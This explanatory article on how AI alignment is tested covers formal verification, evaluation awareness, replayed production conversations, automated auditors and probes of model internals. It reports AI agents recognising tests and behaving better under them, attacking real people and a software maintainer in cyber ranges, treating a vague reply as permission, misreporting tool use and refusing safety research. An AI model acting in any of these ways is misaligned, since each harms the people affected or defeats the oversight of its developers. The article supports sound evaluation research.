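Passing a test on one island doesn't show that a robot is aligned on others, and a manufacturer can't write a new test for every customer's kitchen. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can design environments freely may need only two. A rational agent that passes in both is aligned, within the chosen tolerance, in all of the infinitely many environments with the same situations and the same human reward, even if the available actions and their results differ.

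Amin and Singh needed about 27 environments to find a reward over 1,000 situations, but a tester who already knows the human's reward needs to check only one value per situation.

A pair of gambles shows how this can work. Scale the human's reward so that the worst situation is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In each other situation $s$, the robot can stay there for ever or accept a gamble that leads permanently to the best situation with probability $p$ and to the worst otherwise. The two environments use

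$$p_1 = R(s)+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad p_2 = R(s)-\delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small number. An aligned robot takes every gamble in the first environment and refuses every gamble in the second. For a situation worth 0.6 and a $\delta$ of 0.01, it accepts a 61% chance of the best situation and rejects a 59% chance. A robot that does this everywhere must value each situation within 0.01 of the human's figure, on the same scale. If episodes never end, it can then lose at most 2% of the range of possible totals in any environment made from these situations.

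The test needs only two environments however many situations there are, but the number of choices the tester has to observe grows with the number of situations, reaching about 2,000 for 1,000 situations. Nobody can rebuild a real kitchen so that stepping towards the fridge leads to the best possible outcome 61% of the time, so a test like this would have to use a simulator or a series of hypothetical questions.

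### What the driver's test assumes

The proofs require a *rational* agent, one that acts optimally for a single reward function, and learned policies often don't act that way. The robot that heads for the sink but drops one cup in twenty would answer every question about destinations correctly, so the test would not detect the dropped cups. A neural network may also contain no reward function to question. If engineers attach a language model that answers questions about paths, they have to show that the preferences expressed in its answers also control the arm.

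The robot and the tester must also use the same features. If the tester of the cup robot had listed only "cup at the sink", the only question would have been whether the robot prefers a cup at the sink to a cup left elsewhere. In an ordinary kitchen, the window robot would answer correctly and be certified. Similarly, if no feature concerns the cat, a robot with a large reward for chasing it could pass every question. The result would look like a proof, but it would rest on the false assumption that the robot and the tester use the same features.

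The tester also needs to know the human's reward, which is hard for people to write down. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) describes 2022 research that found major flaws in reward functions for autonomous driving and proposed eight sanity checks for them. If the human's stated reward has the same flaw as the robot's, the robot will pass the test.

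Written rules can also forbid legitimate actions. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) describes language-model agents trained with rules that a program can check, such as which changes an agent may make to a bank account. The program applies each rule exactly, but a rule may not express what its author meant. Of 71 training episodes in which the agent completed its task but broke a rule, 26 contained legitimate actions that the rules refused. The paper recommends first running the untrained agent's episodes through the rules to see whether the rules block anything the task requires.

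Finally, the answers have to be truthful. A robot that recognises the test could answer as the human would and then follow its own reward afterwards. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that no finite test of behaviour can identify alignment in a system that adapts to being tested.

### Proving safety with a model of the environment

Testers don't need a rational agent if they have a complete model of the environment and ask a narrower question. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for checking whether a policy obeys one formal safety rule. The method requires a list of all situations, the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and a policy that always takes the same action in the same situation.

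The method computes two estimates for every situation. The optimistic estimate $e_{\text{opt}}$ is the probability of staying safe if the policy makes the safest possible choice wherever nobody has tested it yet. The pessimistic estimate $e_{\text{pes}}$ assumes the most dangerous choice in all those places. The truth must lie between them:

$$e_{\text{pes}}(s) \le P(\text{safe from } s) \le e_{\text{opt}}(s)$$

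Next, the method ranks situations by how much the choice of action could matter:

$$\text{rank}(s) = \max_{a,a'}\left[e_{\text{opt}}(s,a)-e_{\text{opt}}(s,a')\right]$$

It checks which action the policy takes in the highest-ranked situations, removes the other actions in those situations from the model, and recomputes both estimates, which move closer together with each round. The policy is proven safe from a given situation once the pessimistic estimate there reaches the required level of safety, and proven unsafe if the optimistic estimate drops below that level.

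Suppose a cup robot can fall down the stairs only from one spot on the landing. Before any test, the pessimistic estimate is zero for every position from which the robot could reach that spot and step off. The tester checks what the robot does at that spot and finds that it turns back. Even the worst choices everywhere else can't then lead to a fall, so this one result proves that the robot won't fall from anywhere in the house. A test of actions alone can give this guarantee because it skips only situations where, according to the model, no choice could change the verdict.

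The ranking resembles the formulas for picking critical states, but it uses the model and the safety rule instead of the policy's own action values. So if those action values wrongly make a dangerous choice look unimportant, the error doesn't hide that choice from the tester.

Pranger and colleagues first tried the method on a small grid with lava, surrounded by slippery squares. The agent's position and direction gave 196 possible situations. After 33 queries, the method had proved that the agent would avoid the lava from 145 of them and might enter it from the other 51. When the researchers kept the two estimates but picked situations at random, they had to query the agent in almost every situation. This agent had always started from the same place in training. A second agent, trained from random starting places, was found to be safe wherever safety was possible.

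In the next test, a drone had to have at least a 95% chance of avoiding buildings in gusty wind. The model had 25,517 situations. The researchers tested five policies, each for a different strength of wind disturbance. The three for the weakest disturbances were safe from every situation where safety was possible. The other two were unsafe from 15 and 775 situations where a better policy would have been safe, even though their designers had built them specifically for safety. Ordinary random testing, with 50,000 queries per policy, averaged 613 failed tests for the first of these two and 1,120 for the second, but these results don't show which failures a better policy could have avoided.

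The video game *Skiing* has about 2.2 million situations, and testing every important one took a lot of work. The researchers grouped similar situations and tested a fifth of each group. If any test failed, they marked the whole group unsafe, and if all passed, they marked it safe. This reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five but lost the guarantee, because a group marked safe can contain an untested failure.

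The full method proves facts about the model, so its guarantees hold in a real house only if the model is accurate. The model can also become enormous. Ten objects that can each be in 100 places have $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, possible arrangements. And the method does not yet work for policies that choose partly at random, as language models usually do.

Other methods analyse the neural network itself instead of querying it. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) covers proofs that a policy avoids collisions, tolerates disturbed inputs or completes its task, and notes that such proofs have become harder to obtain as policies have grown. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives a theoretical reason, which is that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. This means no known method can handle every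 case without becoming impractically slow as networks grow. The problem is harder still for an idealised kind of transformer, the design behind most language models. These are worst-case results, so a particular network may still be easy to check.

Even a valid proof covers only the written rules. In *HAVA* (2025), a simulated car learned to obey all the safety and legal rules its designers had given it, but it accelerated abruptly to avoid waiting at a junction. None of the rules covered considerate driving. A proof that the car obeyed its rules would have been correct, but passengers and other drivers could still have reasonably objected to how it drove.

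### Testing a sample of requirements

If one rule is too narrow, testers can use many. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, treat intent as a large collection of requirements. Each has its own measure of loss (a score from 0 to 1 for how badly the system does), its own distribution of test cases, and its own limit on the average loss, so good performance on one requirement can't make up for failure on another. For a self-driving car, one requirement might cover full stops at stop signs and another collisions in dangerous situations.

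Testers draw some of these requirements at random and check each on fresh cases. The system passes only if its average loss in the sample is within the limit for every requirement drawn. Let $\gamma$ now stand for a margin of error, $\epsilon$ for the share of requirements that may be violated by more than that margin, and $\delta$ for the permitted chance of passing a system that violates more. The test needs

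$$n = \left\lceil\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}\right\rceil \text{ requirements and } k = \left\lceil\frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2}\right\rceil \text{ cases for each}$$

With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5% and a margin of 0.1, this comes to 120 requirements with 35 cases each, or 4,200 cases in total. If testers could measure the average loss on each requirement exactly, about 60 requirements would be enough, as in the rule of three. The other 60 compensate for the small number of cases per requirement.

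This test requires no assumptions about rationality or shared features, and it works for any system that stays the same during testing. But a margin of 0.1 is far too loose for some purposes. A requirement that the robot break at most 1% of cups would in effect allow it to break 11%. Reducing the margin to 0.01 raises the total number of cases to about 416,000. A good system can also fail through bad luck if its true loss is close to a limit.

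The test must use newly drawn requirements, because developers may have trained the system to meet the old ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also show how to estimate the gap between performance on the training requirements and on the whole collection. The number of new requirements this takes grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many.

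The guarantee covers only the collection that the testers draw from. Dangers that are rare on the road can make up a large share of it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to build a collection that faithfully represents what people want.

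## What if the system can tell that it is being tested?

All the estimates so far assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in the same situation in real use. This assumption can fail even for a simple robot. Suppose the engineers film every training kitchen with a camera on a tripod, and the cup robot learns to go to the sink when it sees a tripod. Its training doesn't determine what it does without one. If the engineers also film the tests, the robot will pass in all 1,000 layouts but may then leave cups on the floor in every customer's home.

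The robot can react to a tripod without any concept of what it is for. A language model can connect a cue to testing more directly, because its training text includes discussions of how people test AI systems. *Evaluation awareness* is a system's ability to tell, or tendency to suspect, that somebody is testing it.

Let $r$ be the share of test episodes in which the system suspects a test, and $a$ the share of episodes in real use in which it wrongly suspects one. Let $g$ be its failure rate when it suspects a test and $f$ its failure rate when it doesn't. If the test and real use are otherwise alike, their failure rates differ by

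$$p_{\text{use}} - p_{\text{test}} = (r-a)(f-g)$$

The test is accurate if the system suspects it is being tested equally often in testing and in deployment, or if its suspicions don't affect how often it fails. Running more episodes doesn't make either condition true. Importance sampling doesn't help either, because its weights correct only for how often each situation appears.

For example, suppose a system suspects a test in 99% of test episodes and 5% of real ones, and never fails when it suspects one. In a run of 3,000 clean test episodes, it then suspects nothing in only about 30. By the rule of three, those 30 episodes limit $f$, the failure rate when it suspects nothing, to about 10%, so the failure rate in use could be as high as 9.5%. Without evaluation awareness, the limit would be 0.1%.

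A test can also overestimate how often a system will fail in use if the system takes more risks when the situation looks like a game.

### How well models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They report the AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Models and people recognised tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work than in chats.

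Models can often also identify what a test is for. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised tests of alignment (whether a model follows its developers' intentions) and often identified their exact purpose.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify finished episodes as tests or real use. They also used one monitor to search the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that it was in an alignment test, and another to look for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how people will oversee or grade the work.

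The table includes tests for *scheming* (secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend) and *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). In the replayed conversations, the model wrote a new reply to a real user's message.

| Source of episodes | Classified as a test when asked (%) | Reasoning mentions an alignment test (%) | Metagaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
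| Real use | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Replayed real conversations | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100 | 0 | 29.06 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93 | 0 | 1.46 |

The three measures give very different results for the same test. GPT-5.2 classified nearly every AIME episode as a test when asked, but it rarely mentioned grading while solving the problems. The classifier relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py, so its near-perfect record doesn't show that it would recognise a well-disguised test.

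None of these measures gives $r$ directly. Asking a model whether it is being tested can prompt a suspicion it would not have had during the task. A monitor that reads the chain of thought misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down.

Researchers can also look for signs of awareness inside the network. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated test prompts from real-use prompts with an AUC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), which included the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of LLaMA 3.1, found that larger models distinguish the two better. But test prompts may also differ from real ones in style, and a probe could detect that difference even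 if the model doesn't treat it as a sign of testing.

The results for newer models are harder to interpret. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may suspect tests less often, or it may write down its suspicions less often. This doubt is greater for its successor, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The card also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results.

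Agents with tools can investigate their surroundings too. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put an open-source agent in an isolated test environment. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

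A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. OpenAI therefore distinguishes metagaming, in which the model reasons about grading or monitoring, from *oversight gaming*, in which it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result was meant to show.

To measure the difference between $f$ and $g$, researchers have to vary the system's suspicion that it is being tested while keeping the task the same. Apollo Research and OpenAI tried this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). After they trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became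 rarer if it showed awareness of being tested and more common if it didn't. They concluded that this awareness might explain part of the improvement.

For models like this one, $f$ is greater than $g$, so a test they recognise makes them look safer than they are. The result doesn't show how large the effect would be in real use, where the tasks are different and usually offer less temptation.

A model may also behave *worse* because it mistakes a real situation for a test. Anthropic investigated four incidents from cybersecurity evaluations of its Claude models. In each case, the instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. If Claude acted as it did only because it believed its targets were simulated, we can infer little from the incidents about how it would treat targets it knew were real, including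 whether it would hold back.

### An impossibility result and its assumptions

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what a test can establish about a system that may respond to signs of being in a test. A test is a finite procedure $E$, and $\mathcal{H}_E$ is the finite set of interactions it can observe. An *alignment hypothesis* $\theta$ specifies how the system would behave in every possible interaction. It gives a policy

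$$\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$$

where $a$ is the action, $h$ is what has happened so far, and $z$ is any other information the system has. The system is evaluation-aware if its actions depend on a $z$ that is correlated with the test. This definition covers both the robot that reacts to tripods and a model that deliberately behaves well when it suspects a test.

Two hypotheses are equivalent under a test if they give every possible set of results the same probability:

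$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D) \quad \text{for every possible result } D$$

The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The tester sees behaviour only in the finite set $\mathcal{H}_E$.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include some in which the system's behaviour depends on $z$.
3. At least two of the hypotheses agree on everything in $\mathcal{H}_E$ and differ somewhere outside it.

No test of behaviour that uses $E$ can then distinguish those two hypotheses, because the probability of an observed interaction depends on what the tester does and how the system responds, and both are the same under either hypothesis. Repeating the test doesn't help, since it only produces more data from the same distribution.

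Most of the conclusion follows from the third assumption. If two hypotheses predict the same behaviour throughout a test, the test can't separate them, whether or not the system is evaluation-aware. Awareness makes the test harder to improve. Engineers can improve a test for an ordinary fault by including the kind of kitchen where the fault occurs, but testing the tripod robot in an exact copy of a customer's kitchen still gives the wrong result if the copy contains a tripod.

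Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as conditional rather than universal. A tester with good reasons to rule out the rival hypotheses can still draw a conclusion, much as knowing how a system was trained can help resolve ambiguity about its reward. An experiment with a small language model shows that a policy of this kind can exist, but not how often ordinary training would produce one.

Santos-Grueiro still considers behavioural tests informative. They can find specific failures, measure how well a system copes with known disturbances, and provide evidence that some unwanted behaviour does not occur under the test conditions. But they can't, on their own, show that the system has the intended goal in every context.

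The paper also limits how much behaviour can differ between a test and real use:

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;\mathbf{R})}$$

Here $V$ is the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any kind of action, and $I(Z;\mathbf{R})$ measures how much the system's observations reveal about whether it is in a test. $I(Z;\mathbf{R})$ ranges from 0 to about 0.69 if we use natural logarithms and tests are as likely as real use. If the observations reveal nothing, the system must behave the same way in both settings.

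Even a slight leak weakens this guarantee. With a leak of 0.005, less than 1% of the maximum, the probability of a harmful action could still differ by up to 10 percentage points between testing and real use. A developer who wants a failure rate below one in 1,000 would need to hide the test almost perfectly, or have other evidence that the system doesn't use the clues.

### Replaying real conversations

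Developers can make a test hard to recognise by building it from real use. OpenAI described such *production evaluations* in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues later studied how well they predict failures. Developers take random conversations between users and an older model, remove the older model's last reply from each, and let the new model write its own. A grader model then checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in real use.

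After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, so the researchers can compare the forecast with what happened. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For kinds of disallowed content whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

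For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Many rates had barely changed, so that assumption was hard to beat. Among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays gave the better forecast for eight.

The biggest error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a replay would have revealed it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, the replays predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. A developer with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have released the model, and the real rate would have been 3.5 times the limit.

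Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the replay software and the real service. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the replay software had copied the service perfectly. Evaluation awareness probably contributed little to the errors, since GPT-5.2 showed similar levels of it in replays and in real use.

Replays also miss some problems. The researchers designed their search to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occur in at least about three in 100,000 replies. In a service that sends a million replies a day, a fault slightly below that threshold would occur almost 30 times a day. To predict rarer faults, developers would need to extrapolate, as Jones and colleagues did. Old conversations also can't include requests that people will make only once a model can fulfil them.

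Agents are harder to replay because their actions affect files and online services. Letting an untested agent repeat a task on live systems would be dangerous, so Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools. They gave this model the original episode, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated episode and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. When the simulation was made without the extra information, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.

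This is good evidence that an agent replay can be realistic, but the same model, GPT-5.4, both imitated the tools and judged the result. A stronger model might notice clues that GPT-5.4 missed.

Outside researchers usually can't get private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to give outsiders a rough idea of which problems are common.

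### Automated auditors

Replays mostly show ordinary situations, and a model that behaves well in them may still have serious faults that appear only in unusual ones. Anthropic has released two open-source tools that use language models to create unusual situations. Both are a form of failure search, like the methods for simulated robots, but applied to conversations.

With Petri, released in October 2025, a researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences. An *auditor* model then talks to the model under test, makes up the results of that model's tool calls, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript. In a first study, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 scenarios. Some models tried to report their employer for wrongdoing even when the scenario made clear that the act was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.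 This suggests that the models responded partly to the pattern of the story rather than to actual harm. A score that only counted reports of wrongdoing would not reveal this fault.

Bloom, released in December 2025, starts with a description of one behaviour instead. It writes many scenarios that might elicit the behaviour, runs them and reports how often it appears. Anthropic tested Bloom on ten models that researchers had deliberately given odd habits, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from an ordinary model.

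A rate from Bloom applies only to the scenarios Bloom generated. Importance sampling can't convert it into a rate for real use, because nobody knows how likely each scenario is in practice or how likely Bloom was to generate it. The judge can also make mistakes, and an invented company with invented emails may contain clues that it isn't real. Anthropic has since added a filter to Petri meant to catch unrealistic steps.

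In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the research. Refusals may be a problem in themselves, and they also weaken the evidence about sabotage, because a model that refuses the work has no chance to sabotage it. If a model refuses in half of 300 episodes and sabotages none, only the other 150 show what it does when it accepts the work, so the upper limit on its sabotage rate when it accepts is 2% rather than 1%.

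### Examining the model's internals

Santos-Grueiro's theorem applies to tests that use only behaviour. If two models behave identically in a test but would behave differently elsewhere, they must differ internally, so examining their networks could tell them apart.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models, the networks that score answers during training, rate highly. This included odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data, trying unusual prompts, and applying a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team, which could only send queries to the model, did not find it.

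This comparison suggests that access to more than behaviour helps, but it doesn't show how much examining the network helped. The three successful teams could also search the training data, which contained strong clues. They also had reason to expect something unusual, and researchers had planted the objective. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and a failed search is only weak evidence that there isn't.

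Researchers can also change a model's internal activity to test the effect of evaluation awareness. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported suppressing activity associated with recognising artificial situations and then repeating some alignment tests. Misbehaviour increased in some cases. This method gives a more direct estimate of $f-g$ than the chain of thought does, because it doesn't rely on what the model writes. But the suppression may also affect other abilities, so a change in behaviour may not come from the loss of awareness.

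Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to lasting alignment and not to a superficial rule that works only in the test. For example, a probe meant to detect "trying to help the user" might detect only polite wording.

### How the set-up affects the failure rate

AISI's results from 2026 show how strongly a failure rate can depend on the test. In July, AISI ran seven models on two *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It gave the agents access to the real internet so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities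 to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from the incident.

The overall rate was 8.2%, but it varied widely among the seven models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten cases in 43 runs, a rate of about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other case, in 35 runs. The remaining five models had none in 44 runs combined.

If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 would be about 10% to 36%. But one agent left public messages, accounts and other material that later agents found and used, so one run could make misbehaviour in the next more likely. The true uncertainty is therefore larger.

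Several features of the test probably contributed to the agents' behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended limits. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive real people, just as the cup robot's engineers never mentioned the cat. AISI notes that mistakes in the instructions can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

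AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real. Its analysis had mixed results at the time of the report, and in October 2026 the institute published a further investigation of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

In September 2026, AISI tested for similar behaviour in a simulation, where no attack could reach a real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a *supply-chain attack*, which reaches its targets through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI had again switched off Astra's filters against cyberattacks.

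AISI then rewrote the instructions to explicitly limit the model to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions were not the only cause. It had often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A clear refusal might have changed how often it completed an attack. AISI thinks the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

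Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in AISI's ordinary cyber evaluations, every model sometimes tried to cheat, meaning that it took a forbidden or out-of-scope action to complete the task. The table shows how the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol depend on the test and on what counts as a failure.

| AISI test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluations | Any attempt to cheat | 12.6% |
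| Cyber ranges with real internet access | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 1 of 35 runs (2.9%) |
| Simulated internet | Complete supply-chain attack | 6.3% |

The last two rows don't show that Sol behaves better on the real internet, because the simulation counted a different kind of action, used different tasks, and may have offered more opportunities for an attack. With only one bad run in 35, the true rate on the cyber ranges could also easily be above 6.3%.

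Two simulations can even rank the same models differently. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In AISI's simulation, Astra completed supply-chain attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be correct, because an ordinary coding task rarely gives a model a reason to attack other people's software. OpenAI's result is more useful to a company that wants a coding assistant, and AISI's is more useful to one that plans to give an agent difficult security work.

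Set-up also matters in tests of ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a December 2026 test in which GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. An error in the router's configuration had given the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. The network also had no security team to respond to the attack, so the perfect success rate doesn't mean that these models would succeed against a real company. The models were told to attack, so the result doesn't show how often they would do so without being asked.

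### Can realistic tests or internal evidence restore confidence?

The case for realistic tests is that a system can't behave well only in tests if it can't recognise them. This holds whether or not the system has the right goal. If a replayed conversation looks exactly like a real one, a model that behaves well in replays must also behave well in real conversations of the same kind. The replays of GPT-5.2 came close to this standard on all three measures of awareness.

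But newer models may recognise a test that today's models cannot tell from real use, and developers will want to use the same test on them. Developers can check this by asking each new model to tell replays from real use, as Williams and colleagues did, but the check works only if the model answers as well as it can.

Realism can also conflict with safety. AISI opened its cyber ranges to the real internet partly to make the conditions realistic, and real people became targets. It has since decided to restrict internet access and monitor runs as they happen. It aims to keep the tests realistic, but each restriction could help the system tell that it is being tested. For the most dangerous actions, such as an attack on a power grid, no responsible tester would use a real system, so the evidence must always come from an imitation.

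Testers who want realistic tests must also decide which situations to imitate. AISI used information from earlier incidents to develop its tests of Astra. It says that a full assessment would also have to find new kinds of failure, and that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. AISI had not expected the extent or severity of the attack by Mythos 5.

Internal evidence could help because it doesn't require the tester to create the situation in which a system would misbehave. If researchers could read a model's goal from its network, they could predict its behaviour in situations that are too dangerous or too rare to test. The study by Marks and colleagues, which planted an objective in a model, shows that investigators can sometimes find a wrong goal this way, but no method can yet show that a model has no wrong goal. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought has become less revealing,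 which makes such methods more urgent, and it calls for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

Other researchers want to rely less on tests before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, appeared only during monitored internal use, after a 24-hour alignment review. It argues that developers should release models in stages, monitor them continuously and periodically renew their permission to operate. Monitoring real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, although a model might still behave differently where it suspects that nobody is watching. Monitoring also detects a failure only once it is happening, which is too late if a single failure could cause a disaster.
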